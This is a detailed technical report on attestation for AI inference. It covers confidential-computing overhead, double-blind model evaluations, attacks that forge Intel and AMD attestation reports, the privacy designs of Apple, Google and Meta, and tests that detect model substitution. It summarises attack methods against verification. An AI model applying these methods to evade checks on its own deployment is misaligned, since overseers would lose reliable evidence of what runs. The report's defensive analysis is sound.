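185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

The step normally lasted 4.5 milliseconds, so the encrypted commands cut throughput by a third. Software can avoid most of this loss by recording the whole sequence of commands and having the GPU replay it in response to a single command. It can also copy finished tokens in the background so that the GPU doesn't have to wait. A single B200 lost 34% to 39% of its throughput with standard software and less than 1% with both fixes, although Asad and Grunseid used a different model for the second test.

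The same mechanism probably accounts for much of the loss that Schambach and colleagues found. Their losses shrank as the GPU handled more requests at once, as expected if a fixed delay per step were spread over more work. But they used a different chip and different software, and nobody has shown that the fixes would help there. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low figure, so a buyer should ask for a test of the vendor's own set-up.

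| Study | GPU | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4% to 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 15% to 17% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | 35% to 63% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | One B200 | 34% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | One to eight B200s | Under 1% to about 3% |

If confidential mode reduces throughput by a share x and the machine's hourly price stays the same, the cost per token is multiplied by 1/(1 − x). A 3% loss makes each token about 3% more expensive, and a 63% loss makes it 2.7 times as expensive. Even the worst of these results is far below the 48-fold gap in Attestable Audits.

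A medical chatbot may lose more performance than the best figures suggest. When Asad and Grunseid ran a 229-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, the performance loss was about 1% for replies of 2,048 tokens but 14% for replies of 256 tokens, roughly the length of a short answer to a patient. The main overhead with several GPUs is encrypting the data they exchange while processing the question, which takes up a larger share of the total time when the reply is short.

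Capacity can also run out earlier in confidential mode. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the larger model stopped getting faster at about 32 simultaneous requests, compared with about 40 in normal mode. They recommend reserving 15% to 25% more capacity as a starting point. The hospital's vendor should run its load tests with confidential mode on, or the chatbot might slow down sharply on a busy day.

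These throughput figures exclude the attestation check, which Schambach and colleagues timed separately at about 1.2 seconds for the CPU and GPU together. That delay is acceptable at the start of a session. However, they kept the verifier on the same machine to avoid network delays, and they skipped part of the verification because Intel's standard software couldn't verify the signature of their pre-production server.

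### Tests on a company's own model

In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot of the kind of evaluation that Schnabl and colleagues proposed, in which neither side sees the other's secrets. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a non-profit. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts in GPU enclaves on Google Cloud. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the replies. OpenMined, another non-profit, supplied the software.

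This went further than an earlier pilot that OpenMined ran with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The pilot used an H100 enclave, a public set of biology questions, and an open-source model in place of Anthropic's own, according to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. NIST, a US government agency, has since announced a joint research agreement with OpenMined on the same methods (*CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*).

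The Google pilot shows that a large company will put a commercial model through such a test. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper on the pilot, reports that the main obstacle is now the time people need to agree on contracts and review each other's code, rather than computing cost. A hospital would face the same work on a smaller scale.

The prompts were less well protected than the weights because Google owned both the model and the data centre. It is fairly easy to keep the weights from outside evaluators who never touch the machine, but keeping the prompts from Google depended on the hardware being secure against the company that physically controls it. Evaluators worried about this could ask to use a rival's cloud.

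Flash-Lite is also a small model by the standards of the leading companies. *Double Blind Evals* lists clusters of many machines as the next step, since the largest models have trillions of parameters. PAL\*M has the same limit, as it runs on one CPU and one GPU. Asad and Grunseid tested up to eight GPUs in one server. They point out that confidential mode blocks the fast direct route that GPUs in different servers normally use to exchange data. The overhead for a model spread over several servers, which they did not measure, could therefore be much higher than 3%.

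### What the designers assumed about the operator

The simulated attacks on these systems were mild compared with what a determined operator could try. Digital signatures are designed to break when even one byte of the signed document changes. Jin and colleagues caught all 210 of their alterations, which confirmed that they had connected the parts correctly. That result is almost no evidence of how the system would hold up against an operator who owns the server and has months to work on it.

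Chantasantitam and colleagues went further and checked PAL\*M's protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for ways an attacker could defeat a protocol. They confirmed that someone who controls the host's software and the network can't forge or replay a report, provided that the hardware's keys stay secret. The proof covers a model of the protocol, so it doesn't rule out bugs in the code. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical and side-channel attacks.

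Jin and colleagues trust AWS to measure the program correctly and protect the signing key. Schambach and colleagues assume an attacker who can probe the server's memory, but they tested speed, not resistance to probing. Schnabl and colleagues rely on isolation and memory encryption to keep out someone with physical access. These assumptions are reasonable for a first prototype, but if the hospital is mainly worried about a dishonest vendor with its own server room, they take for granted the protection it needs most.

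Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on TEEs from several manufacturers to reduce dependence on any one of them. A relying party could then choose which report to trust, or require all of them to agree, in which case a forger would have to break every TEE. However, this weakens secrecy, since a flaw in any one of the TEEs could expose the model or the test questions.

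## Attacks that forge hardware attestations

The prototypes assume that a chip's signing key stays secret and that a signed measurement is true. Since 2025, researchers have broken both assumptions on server processors from Intel and AMD, in one case with $159 of parts. These demonstrations show how little a dishonest operator would need to forge an attestation, but not how often operators cheat this way.

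### Attacks by someone who can open the server

A server's processor encrypts the data it keeps in memory, but anyone who opens the case can reach the separate modules that hold it. Four recent attacks use a small device fitted between the processor and a memory module. DDR4 is the older type of server memory and DDR5 is the newer one.

| Attack | Equipment | Hardware affected | What the researchers could do |
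|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Take a signing key and forge reports |
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Corrupt protected memory or restore old contents |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | On Intel, take a signing key and forge reports; on AMD, take keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine |
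| DDRop, September 2026 | $159 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | On Intel TDX, get a genuine signature on a false measurement; on AMD, tamper with protected virtual machines |

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. The $50 figure for Battering RAM comes from its designers, as quoted by The Hacker News, a security news site. WireTap took under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a staff member of the blockchain company Ritual. An older attack, BadRAM, needed less than $10 of equipment to fake AMD's reports, according to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*.

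TEE.fail matters most for the hospital's checks. Chuang and colleagues took the key from an Intel machine whose status was "UpToDate", the best result Intel's verification can return, so requiring a minimum firmware version would not have stopped them. With that key they could sign a report about any software on any machine, including one with no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU work outside a TEE, by presenting another computer's GPU report as their own. Nesting the GPU's report inside the CPU's is meant to prevent this, but it fails once someone can forge the CPU's report.

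On AMD's Zen 5 processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted a program's keys rather than the chip's attestation key. Stealing a program's keys can do similar damage. If the stolen key protected the hospital's session, the vendor could answer patients from another machine while the hospital believed it was still talking to the approved program.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) made a genuine Intel chip sign a report in which a virtual machine under their control had the measurement of a trusted one. The attack doesn't require a stolen key. The attacker has to visit the server once, briefly, and can do the rest through software. The $159 cost excludes research and assembly, but the team has published the designs, so another attacker can skip most of the research. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes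 that earlier DDR5 attacks only observed memory traffic, whereas DDRop changes what the processor reads.

### What Intel and AMD promise

Intel and AMD both consider these attacks out of scope. Intel confirmed in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the new research does not change its earlier statement of that position. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, it also declined to act on a related report because the attack was out of scope. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could change how its current processors encrypt memory, so the weakness will last as long as the hardware stays in service.

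AMD has made at least one exception. In December 2025 it released fixes for another attack that required physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the fixes as an extra layer of defence. AMD may therefore fix a physical flaw that it considers "out of scope", but it hasn't promised to.

In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) rejects the chipmakers' position, arguing that physical access is exactly what this technology is supposed to withstand. The chipmakers are right about their own documents, in which they promise protection against someone who removes the memory and reads it later but not against someone who attaches equipment to a running server. Schneier's view is probably closer to what buyers believe, since sellers often advertise confidential computing as protection from the cloud provider itself. The hospital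 should go by the documents, because they determine what the manufacturer will fix.

### Attacks through software alone

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026), Shen and Qin recovered the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, derive their signing keys. The attacker needs full control of the server's software and start-up firmware, but no physical access or special equipment. With the secret, they can forge a valid report for any firmware version.

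AMD responded separately to the two parts of the attack. The first part runs the attacker's code on the chip's security processor. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls this a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021 and that modern firmware prevents. The second part extracts the secret. In AMD's reply, which Shen and Qin reproduce, an internal expert saw no need for action because this part depends on the first.

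That answer would reassure a hospital that ran its own server and kept the firmware current, but it doesn't help a hospital that can't trust the server's operator. The operator can reinstall the old firmware, recover the secret and then issue reports that claim the newest version. Those reports pass the minimum-version check, which is meant to catch old firmware. The hospital's simplest defence is to refuse reports from Milan processors.

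Newer AMD processors have had a series of flaws in how SEV-SNP starts up. Researchers at ETH Zurich have published at least four such attacks since October 2025:

- RMPocalypse came first, and AMD has released fixes, as The Hacker News (2025) reported.
- Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, in *FABRICKED*, forged attestation reports through software alone. They confirmed the attack on Zen 5, and AMD's firmware updates also cover older generations, according to Tom's Hardware.
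- Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, in *BREAKFAST*, tricked the chip's security processor into writing values that the attacker had chosen.
- Mior, which the team made public in November 2026, gives a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one.

The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS (the start-up firmware), plus a plug-in device such as a graphics card. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the researchers' page, calls the attack software-only. The team tested it on one Zen 5 processor and thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 may be vulnerable too.

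In the worked example, the hospital refused Thursday's build because its measurement was b20f instead of 7c1e. An operator using Mior could have obtained a report with 7c1e for that build. Every check would have passed, and patients would have used a chatbot with a weakened guardrail.

AMD lists a firmware fix for Mior dated August 12, but it planned to give server makers the full platform update only in December. Server makers then have to pass the update on to operators, who have to install it. Once the fix is available, the hospital can require it by raising its minimum firmware version. This should work against Mior, because the team falsified the measurement rather than the firmware version, but it wouldn't work on a Milan chip whose secret has leaked.

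The companion attack, Skyfall, reads secrets from a virtual machine but does not forge reports. Researchers from ETH Zurich and Google used it to recover a disk-encryption key in a test.

The list of AMD attacks may only reflect where researchers have looked, so it doesn't show that Intel's software is safer. In August 2026, Intel released updates for high-severity flaws in its TDX software (Intel, 2026). On the same day, it corrected the library that checks TDX reports, which could return too little detail about a platform's security (Intel, 2026). In November, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported further critical flaws in Intel's TDX software. Some fixes for that round of Intel and AMD advisories were still pending at the time.

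### Genuine reports from the wrong machine

An attacker may be able to defeat remote attestation without forging a report. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to an encrypted connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that all seven let an attacker divert the connection, so that a client verified a legitimate server but encrypted its data to a malicious one. The affected systems include Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp.

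The hospital similarly ties its sessions to reports with a hash of the session key, so it should ask which binding method the vendor uses and whether anyone has analysed it formally. The Internet Engineering Task Force is adding formal verification to its work on a standard for these connections.

### When the party under check owns the machine

Chipmakers designed confidential virtual machines for a customer who rents a server and distrusts the software that controls it. The customer chooses which program to run and checks the attestation report. The cloud provider has a reputation to protect and little to gain from tampering with its own servers.

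A safety attestation can reverse these roles. A leading AI developer may own the data centre that a regulator wants to check, and a chatbot vendor may keep its servers on its own premises. Either could profit from a false report, for example by serving a cheaper model or hiding a training run, and either already has the access that the attacks require. At these prices, the equipment would deter a dishonest operator less than the difficulty of finding the skills and keeping the attack secret.

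A physical attack is harder to keep secret in a large company. The Ritual essay, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, points out that someone would have to get the equipment past guards and biometric locks, install it on a live server and retrieve the data, so several people would know about it. In a small vendor's server room, one person might be able to carry out the attack alone.

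A vendor that rents servers from a big cloud company can still carry out a physical attack. It can't open Google's servers, but it can buy its own server, attack that and send patients there. A standard report shows that a chip is genuine but not where it is. According to the same essay, Google's ordinary TDX service adds no signature of its own, so someone could run Google's published firmware in a basement and produce a report that looks the same.

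### Naming the adversary

A buyer can't tell from the label "hardware-rooted" alone whether an assurance level protects against the vendor. The level's definition should include the strongest adversary it withstands, just as the EU defines its cybersecurity levels partly by attackers' skills and resources.

| Adversary | What they control | Value of a valid report against them | What else the relying party needs |
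|---|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder | Nothing at first, but may break into the server's ordinary software | High, unless the attested program has a flaw | Code review and prompt updates |
| Rogue administrator | The hypervisor and perhaps the start-up firmware, but not the hardware | Fairly high on patched processors; low while a known flaw lacks a fix; almost none on Milan | A minimum firmware version and a list of refused processors |
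| Operator with physical possession | All the software and the server itself | Low on current Intel and AMD servers | Someone else in charge of the hardware, or seals and inspections |
| Chip vendor | The design and the root keys | None, because the report assumes the vendor is honest | Another vendor's hardware, or evidence that doesn't depend on a chip |

The right row depends on the claim and on who would gain from falsifying it. A hospital worried about a burglar or a careless employee can rely on a patched server. If it suspects the vendor of cutting costs, it should assume the vendor has physical possession of the server until it has evidence that someone else does.

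Governments can turn an honest company into one of these adversaries. De Meulemeester and colleagues list legally compelled access, along with dishonest staff and tampering during delivery, as ways an attacker could reach a server. The Ritual essay speculates that a US national security letter, a demand for records that the recipient must keep secret, could also force a chipmaker to disclose keys. This is unproven, but it would concern the parties to an international treaty. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so China would have reason to treat the chip vendor as an adversary.

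The level also needs a date and a list of the hardware it covers, since one new paper can lower a processor's level. For the hospital, a useful statement would be "withstands a rogue administrator, on Zen 5 processors with the Mior fix, reviewed every three months".

### Tying machines to known data centres

One defense against physical attacks is to prove that the server is in a building where the vendor has no physical access to it. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds a second signed report from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that the cloud provider certifies, and checks that the TPM's report and the processor's report come from the same machine. A forger with a stolen Intel key would then also have to defeat the provider's part of the check.

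Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Intel TDX servers at Google Cloud. Their design matches the two reports using registers for software loaded after launch. AMD's SEV-SNP lacks these registers, so the prototype doesn't yet work with it.

The design assumes that the data centre is honest, on the grounds that a provider caught tampering would lose far more in reputation than it could gain. This assumption is reasonable when a small chatbot vendor rents from a large cloud company. It is much weaker when the cloud company is also the AI developer being checked, because the second signature is then the developer's self-attestation about its own data centre.

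An industry project, also called Proof of Cloud, has three levels. At the first level, human witnesses confirm that a provider controls a particular machine. The second uses the cryptographic link designed by Rezabek and colleagues, and the third adds continuous monitoring. When the Ritual essay appeared in 2026, only the first level was operating, and the project's public register of machines was not yet searchable. Sending a witness to every processor would be slow for a large cloud but is manageable for a vendor with ten servers.

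The hospital's auditor could do the witness's job by visiting the data centre, recording each processor's identity and giving the hospital a list of the only chips it should accept. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists as a stricter alternative to checking the location. The method fails if the cloud provider hides the identities of individual chips, which AMD allows.

Some cloud providers already sign a statement about location. The Ritual essay notes that Microsoft Azure's virtual machines and AWS Nitro reports both carry the provider's signature. Intel has also published a specification, Platform Ownership Endorsement, that lets an operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. The tools for this weren't available when the essay appeared, and AMD had announced no equivalent.

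### Revocation, enclosures and inspection

Revoking a stolen key's certificate works only if someone knows about the theft. An operator who steals a key from its own server has no reason to tell anyone, and its forged reports look like genuine ones. Revocation doesn't address DDRop or Mior directly, because in those attacks a genuine chip signs the false measurement with its own key.

Intel's ownership endorsements would make recovery easier. An operator could reset a processor to give it a new identity, and the old endorsement would no longer apply to it. Any report forged under the old identity would then fail a check against current endorsements.

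A tamper-evident enclosure would make it harder to fit a device. FIPS 140-3's upper physical levels already require cases that detect break-ins and erase keys, but ordinary AI servers have memory modules that technicians can swap. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports a new physical defence, though apparently for AMD's Versal line of programmable chips rather than its server processors. Someone other than the operator would also have to seal the server, check the seal, and return for every repair.

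An unannounced inspection might find the device used in DDRop, because it has to be in the server during the attack. With TEE.fail, however, the operator could extract the key, remove the equipment and pass every later inspection. An inspector would therefore have to see the server before the operator first had it, or the hospital would have to rely on records of who had handled it since manufacture.

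Experts can also inspect the design. Google spent five months in 2025 reviewing two features of Intel TDX with Intel's researchers, and Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature* reports that they found five vulnerabilities, all now patched. Such reviews reduce the risk from software attacks, but they can't protect existing processors from attacks that use equipment attached to the memory connection. The Trustless TEE Initiative wants to build open chips that outsiders can inspect without destroying them. According to the Ritual essay, those chips are years away.

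### Several manufacturers at once

Open chips would reduce the need to trust a chip vendor, but buyers can already guard against a dishonest vendor by using TEEs from several manufacturers, as Schnabl and colleagues suggested for audits. If the TEEs' reports have to agree, no single manufacturer can falsify the result.

This gives less protection against an operator who holds all the machines. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of forging a report on each of two machines. If the attempts were independent, the chance of forging both would be

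0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

They would not be independent if the same person owned both machines and had already learned how to attack memory. The true chance could then be close to 10%. TEE.fail and DDRop each affected both Intel and AMD, although neither paper reported forging AMD's attestation reports.

Using different operators helps more, because if two organisations run the same test and only one cheats, their results should disagree. Like using several manufacturers, this also weakens secrecy. The hospital could reasonably pay a second operator to repeat a safety test, but doing the same for every patient's question would roughly double the cost of the service and expose private conversations to another company.

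## Attested AI services in use

Apple, Google and Meta use attestation in AI services for consumers. When a phone isn't powerful enough for a request, it sends the request to a server that isolates the data in hardware, and the company claims that even its own staff can't read the data. Protection from the company itself is harder to guarantee than protection from a cloud provider, because the company often owns the servers too.

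| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Google's Private AI Compute | WhatsApp's Private Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Apple's staff can't get around the privacy protections | Google's servers use the data only for the user's request | Messages don't become available to Meta or anyone else |
| Hardware root | Apple chips; Intel, NVIDIA and Google chips on Google Cloud | AMD processors and Google's own AI chips | AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs |
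| What outsiders can inspect | Images of every production build | Hashes only, as of November 2025 | Programs, but not models or prompts |
| Public log | Yes, tamper-evident | Yes, a ledger of hashes | Yes, a simple log at Cloudflare |
| Who checks the attestation | The user's device | Google's internal systems | The WhatsApp app |
| Outside scrutiny | Researchers, with bounties of up to $1 million | One review; main findings low-risk, fixes under way | Two reviews; 28 and 21 findings, with 16 fixed in each |

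### WhatsApp's Private Processing

Meta first built Private Processing so that an AI model could summarise private WhatsApp messages without revealing them to the company. It now also supports chats with an AI, and *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta is extending it to smart glasses.

The WhatsApp app acts as the verifier. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026), the app sends a nonce, follows the certificates to AMD's root key and requires a minimum firmware version. It also requires a recent signature on the software hashes from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. The first server then applies the same checks to the servers that run the models. Users don't have to do anything, but they rely on a closed-source app written by Meta. A user who doubts the app can turn on reports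 (off by default) and export the attestation evidence for someone else to check.

Meta hired two security companies to review the system before launch. Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks on it in February 2025 and assumed that attackers could be Meta insiders with physical access.

| Outcome | High severity | Medium | Low | Informational | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
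| Partly fixed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Not fixed | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total found | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 |

Several of the flaws were in basic steps of remote attestation. The server loaded some settings after the hardware took its measurement, so an insider could have used those settings to run malicious code without changing the report. Reports contained no nonce, so someone who stole a report and its session keys could have reused them on a fake server indefinitely. The app accepted the firmware version stated in the report instead of checking it against AMD's certificate. According to Trail of Bits, Meta fixed all three. If a company with Meta's resources made these mistakes, the hospital should expect a small vendor's first version to have similar ones.

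*Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli et al., 2025) reports the other review, which took NCC Group 115 person-days. NCC Group found three medium-risk issues, 14 low-risk and four informational. Meta fixed 16, planned work on one and accepted the risk of the other four. NCC Group's ratings account for how hard a flaw is to exploit, so the absence of high-risk findings doesn't contradict Trail of Bits' review. Both companies noticed the firmware mistake, but most of the findings appear on only one of the two lists. Although the reviews differed somewhat in scope, the small overlap suggests that a third reviewer would probably have found more.

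Bakos Lang and colleagues also objected to how Meta described its transparency log. Cloudflare signed hashes and published them, so users had to trust Cloudflare to list everything it signed, but Meta's documents used the vocabulary of logs in which outsiders can verify mathematically that an entry is present. Meta's current paper acknowledges that this is a simple log. Bakos Lang and colleagues add that Cloudflare's contract is with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users, so users depend mainly on Cloudflare's concern for its reputation.

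Inspection can also come too late. Meta releases its programs to eligible researchers, but it may hold a program back, typically for up to 90 days, if the program contains a security fix that a supplier hasn't announced yet. Base images expire within weeks, so an image could go into service and be retired before any researcher sees it. Trail of Bits recommended that an outside reviewer examine such images in the meantime and publish the result.

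The privacy claim has an exception for web searches. If the AI needs current information, it writes a search query and sends it unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search company. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity, and it limits each prompt to five queries of up to 100 characters each. Those 500 characters could still include a patient's diagnosis and medicines. Users can see the queries and turn searching off.

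Meta says it wants to preserve the level of privacy that end-to-end encryption provides, though it accepts that the technology behind its AI service needs different guarantees. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) dispute that secure messaging and AI are compatible. The physical attacks on AMD processors support their caution, since Meta runs the data centres and so has physical access to the machines. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines, which makes it harder to add an unknown server undetected but doesn't rule out tampering with a listed one.

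### Google's Private AI Compute

In Google's system, the phone encrypts its request with a public key that Google has built into the software. A Google service called Keystore holds the matching private key and uses it only for servers with a valid token. Another Google service, Borg Prime, issues the token after checking the server's attestation report, which the phone doesn't check itself.

Google is therefore both the attester and the verifier. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) conclude that users get strong protection from a rogue administrator, but that Google could expose their data if it decided to do so "as a whole organization". They consider this unavoidable because Google designs the chips that process the data. For a user who distrusts Google, the evidence amounts to self-attestation, even though it is backed by hardware.

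The review took NCC Group 100 person-days. Its most notable findings were a way to identify users from the timing of their requests, ways to overload the service, and a weakness in the connection protocol. The reviewers rated the overload and protocol problems low-risk and the timing attack hard to exploit. Google said it was working to address the findings, but argued that the number of simultaneous users already hides the timing of any one request.

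Anderson and colleagues couldn't check everything directly. To confirm that a crash wouldn't save private data to a file, they watched over a shared screen while Google crashed its own programs. They relied on Google's statement that only three programs handle unprotected user data. The review didn't cover the AMD platform or the phone apps. Google calls the review a first step and plans to let others verify more of the system.

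### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple gives outsiders more to inspect. When it announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, it promised to publish the software image of every production build and to have its devices send data only to servers that attest to publicly listed software (quoted in Willison, 2024). MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes tools that let researchers check the consistency of the public software log, run a release on a Mac and modify it to look for flaws. Apple has also published the source code of some components. AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* reports a top reward of $1 million for running arbitrary code with arbitrary permissions.

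A bounty programme attracts more people than a single review, but it doesn't produce a list of what they examined. A part of the system with no reported flaws may be sound, or nobody may have looked at it closely.

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two measures that address weaknesses in ordinary hardware attestation. Apple keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the service, so a genuine chip running elsewhere shouldn't qualify. For components that could leak user data, the attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so one stolen key shouldn't be enough to forge it. Because Apple approves the software and Google controls the building, it is also harder for either company to cheat alone.

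Apple said it would publish the binaries and phase in the full protections over a summer preview, so the announcement is better evidence of the design than of what was running on the first day.

### Anthropic's published design

Anthropic worked with Pattern Labs, an AI security company, on a design for a similar service. Their paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out principles, risks and a sketch of a system. It doesn't describe a deployed service, so it isn't evidence that Claude's users have this protection.

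The paper separates two aims of confidential AI, hiding the user's prompts from the operator and hiding the model's weights from the cloud provider or thieves. A system can do either without the other, so a vendor that advertises "confidential AI" to a hospital might be protecting only its own weights. The paper treats letting users verify the program that handles their data as optional, but notes that without this, users have to trust the model's owner.

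### What the reviews can establish

These services show that attestation can work in consumer products, and the reviews show which mistakes competent engineers make. Both are much weaker evidence that nobody has read a user's data since the reviews, because an insider who had stolen a key would keep the theft secret.

The reviews also go out of date quickly. Meta releases a new base image about once a week, and the reviewers examined an early version. Meta and Google chose and paid their reviewers, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. The published lists of embarrassing flaws suggest that these reviewers looked hard, but the number of findings doesn't show which service is better, because a longer review of a better system could easily produce a longer list.

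### Privacy attestation and safety attestation

Apple, Google and Meta use attestation mainly to support privacy claims. Apple's core requirements are that servers keep no data after a request, that technology enforces the guarantees, that staff have no special access, that attackers can't single out a user, and that outsiders can verify all this. These requirements don't cover whether the answers are safe.

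Privacy is well suited to attestation because it depends largely on where a program sends data, which a reviewer can determine by reading the code. But a reviewer can't tell from the code whether harmful medical advice is rare, as the hospital claims in (c).

Two of the services run a safety filter inside protected hardware. Google's AI Safety Modules check responses for copyrighted material and compliance with Google's policies. In WhatsApp's summary feature, a second model called Output Guard checks each summary against Meta's standards. Output Guard is the closest match in these services to claim (b), that guardrail G screens every reply. It runs in its own TEE, and the server verifies its attestation before sending it summaries, so Meta couldn't quietly replace it with an unlisted program.

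Output Guard's model and prompt are private. Outsiders can see from a hash that Meta has changed the guard, but not what it blocks. Bakos Lang and colleagues read the prompts and judged them suitable, but gave no failure rate. *WhatsApp's Hidden AI Instructions Told Chatbot Not to Mention Privacy Complaints* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports on instructions that users were not meant to see. If a Private Processing prompt contained such an instruction, the public log would show only its hash.

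### Monitoring misuse without reading prompts

An operator that can't read prompts also can't easily see how people misuse its service. Meta has gone unusually far in limiting what it can see. Its design hides the classifiers' results from the company, and even the amount of data sent to the classifiers, because the size could reveal what a classifier decided. Meta also uses anonymous credentials, and its servers don't retain requests after answering them.

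A filter inside the TEE can still block a dangerous reply. But Meta can't use stored conversations to notice that one person has tried 100 versions of the same forbidden question, or to collect the filter's mistakes and improve the filter. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching transcripts it had kept, and an operator without transcripts would have had to find them some other way.

One compromise is to release only totals, such as the number of replies blocked each day. This reveals little about any one conversation if there are a million, but if there is only one, the total shows what happened in it. Users could also choose to report bad answers, though someone trying to misuse the service wouldn't report them.

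The hospital can resolve the conflict more easily by keeping its own copy of the conversations. The vendor's staff would see none of them, while the hospital's clinicians could score a sample for harm and look for patients in danger. The hospital would then be responsible for monitoring, so the contract should state who does it and how the vendor learns about failures. The conflict is much harder to resolve for a public chatbot, because there is no customer like the hospital to keep and review the conversations.

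### Darkbloom's trust labels

Darkbloom, a network that runs AI requests on other people's Macs, attaches a trust level to each response. The label appears in a header, a short field that accompanies the reply, as either "self_signed" or "hardware". Darkbloom lists these differences:

| Check | self_signed | hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Identity key held in the Mac's security chip | Yes | Yes |
| Program matches an approved hash | Yes | Yes |
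| Security settings rechecked every five minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Apple certificate vouching for the device | No | Yes |

The levels' names are misleading, because a "self_signed" Mac also uses a hardware key. The levels differ in who vouches for the machine. At the lower level, the evidence comes from the Mac itself. At the higher level, the Mac also has a certificate chain that leads to Apple, so a forger would have to defeat Apple's check as well. Both levels have the same encryption and protections against the Mac's owner.

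Because every response carries a label, the hospital's software could automatically reject anything below "hardware". But the label is only text in a header, so software that reads it without checking the certificates trusts Darkbloom's coordinator, the service that approves machines and routes requests to them. The label is also not evidence of safety, since none of the checks that determine it covers a guardrail or a test score.

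### Evidence of adoption

Adoption figures for signed records of what AI agents do are much less informative than they look. Infosecurity Magazine's figure for TRACE, nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, comes to about 1,900 a day. Automated tests at 100 projects could account for all of them if each project downloaded the library 20 times a day:

100 × 20 × 70 days = 140,000 downloads

In that case, there might be no agent producing TRACE records for a real customer. Download counts could also understate use, because a large company could download the library once and use it on thousands of machines.

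Capacity figures don't measure use either. Google says its infrastructure can serve millions of queries a second, but that isn't a count of the requests that Private AI Compute handles. It would be more useful to know how many organisations sign records in live services, what share of their agents' actions the records cover, and how often customers have refused a transaction because a record was missing or invalid.

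## Checks on inference that do not trust the hardware

A vendor with its own server room might forge a hardware report, so the hospital may want evidence that doesn't depend on a chip for claim (a), that the evaluated model is the one in service. The hospital could run a statistical test that compares the chatbot's answers with those of a reference copy of the model, or have a second party rerun some of the requests, which is called recomputation. The vendor could also supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a particular model produced a reply without revealing the model's weights.

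### Statistical tests

Most statistical tests require only sending prompts and reading replies, which any customer can do. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried several of these tests against providers that cheat in different ways. One way is quantisation, in which the provider stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory. Another is mixed routing, in which the provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model.

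| Test | What it caught | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that learns each model's writing style | Different models (98% accuracy in earlier work) and different sizes of one model (about 80%) | Quantised models, where accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing |
| Asking the model what it is | The model's family and developer | Its size and precision; instructions to claim another name often worked |
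| A statistical comparison of two sets of replies | Quantised versions of larger models, if they answered every request | Most quantised smaller models; mixtures with 20% of replies from the quantised model |
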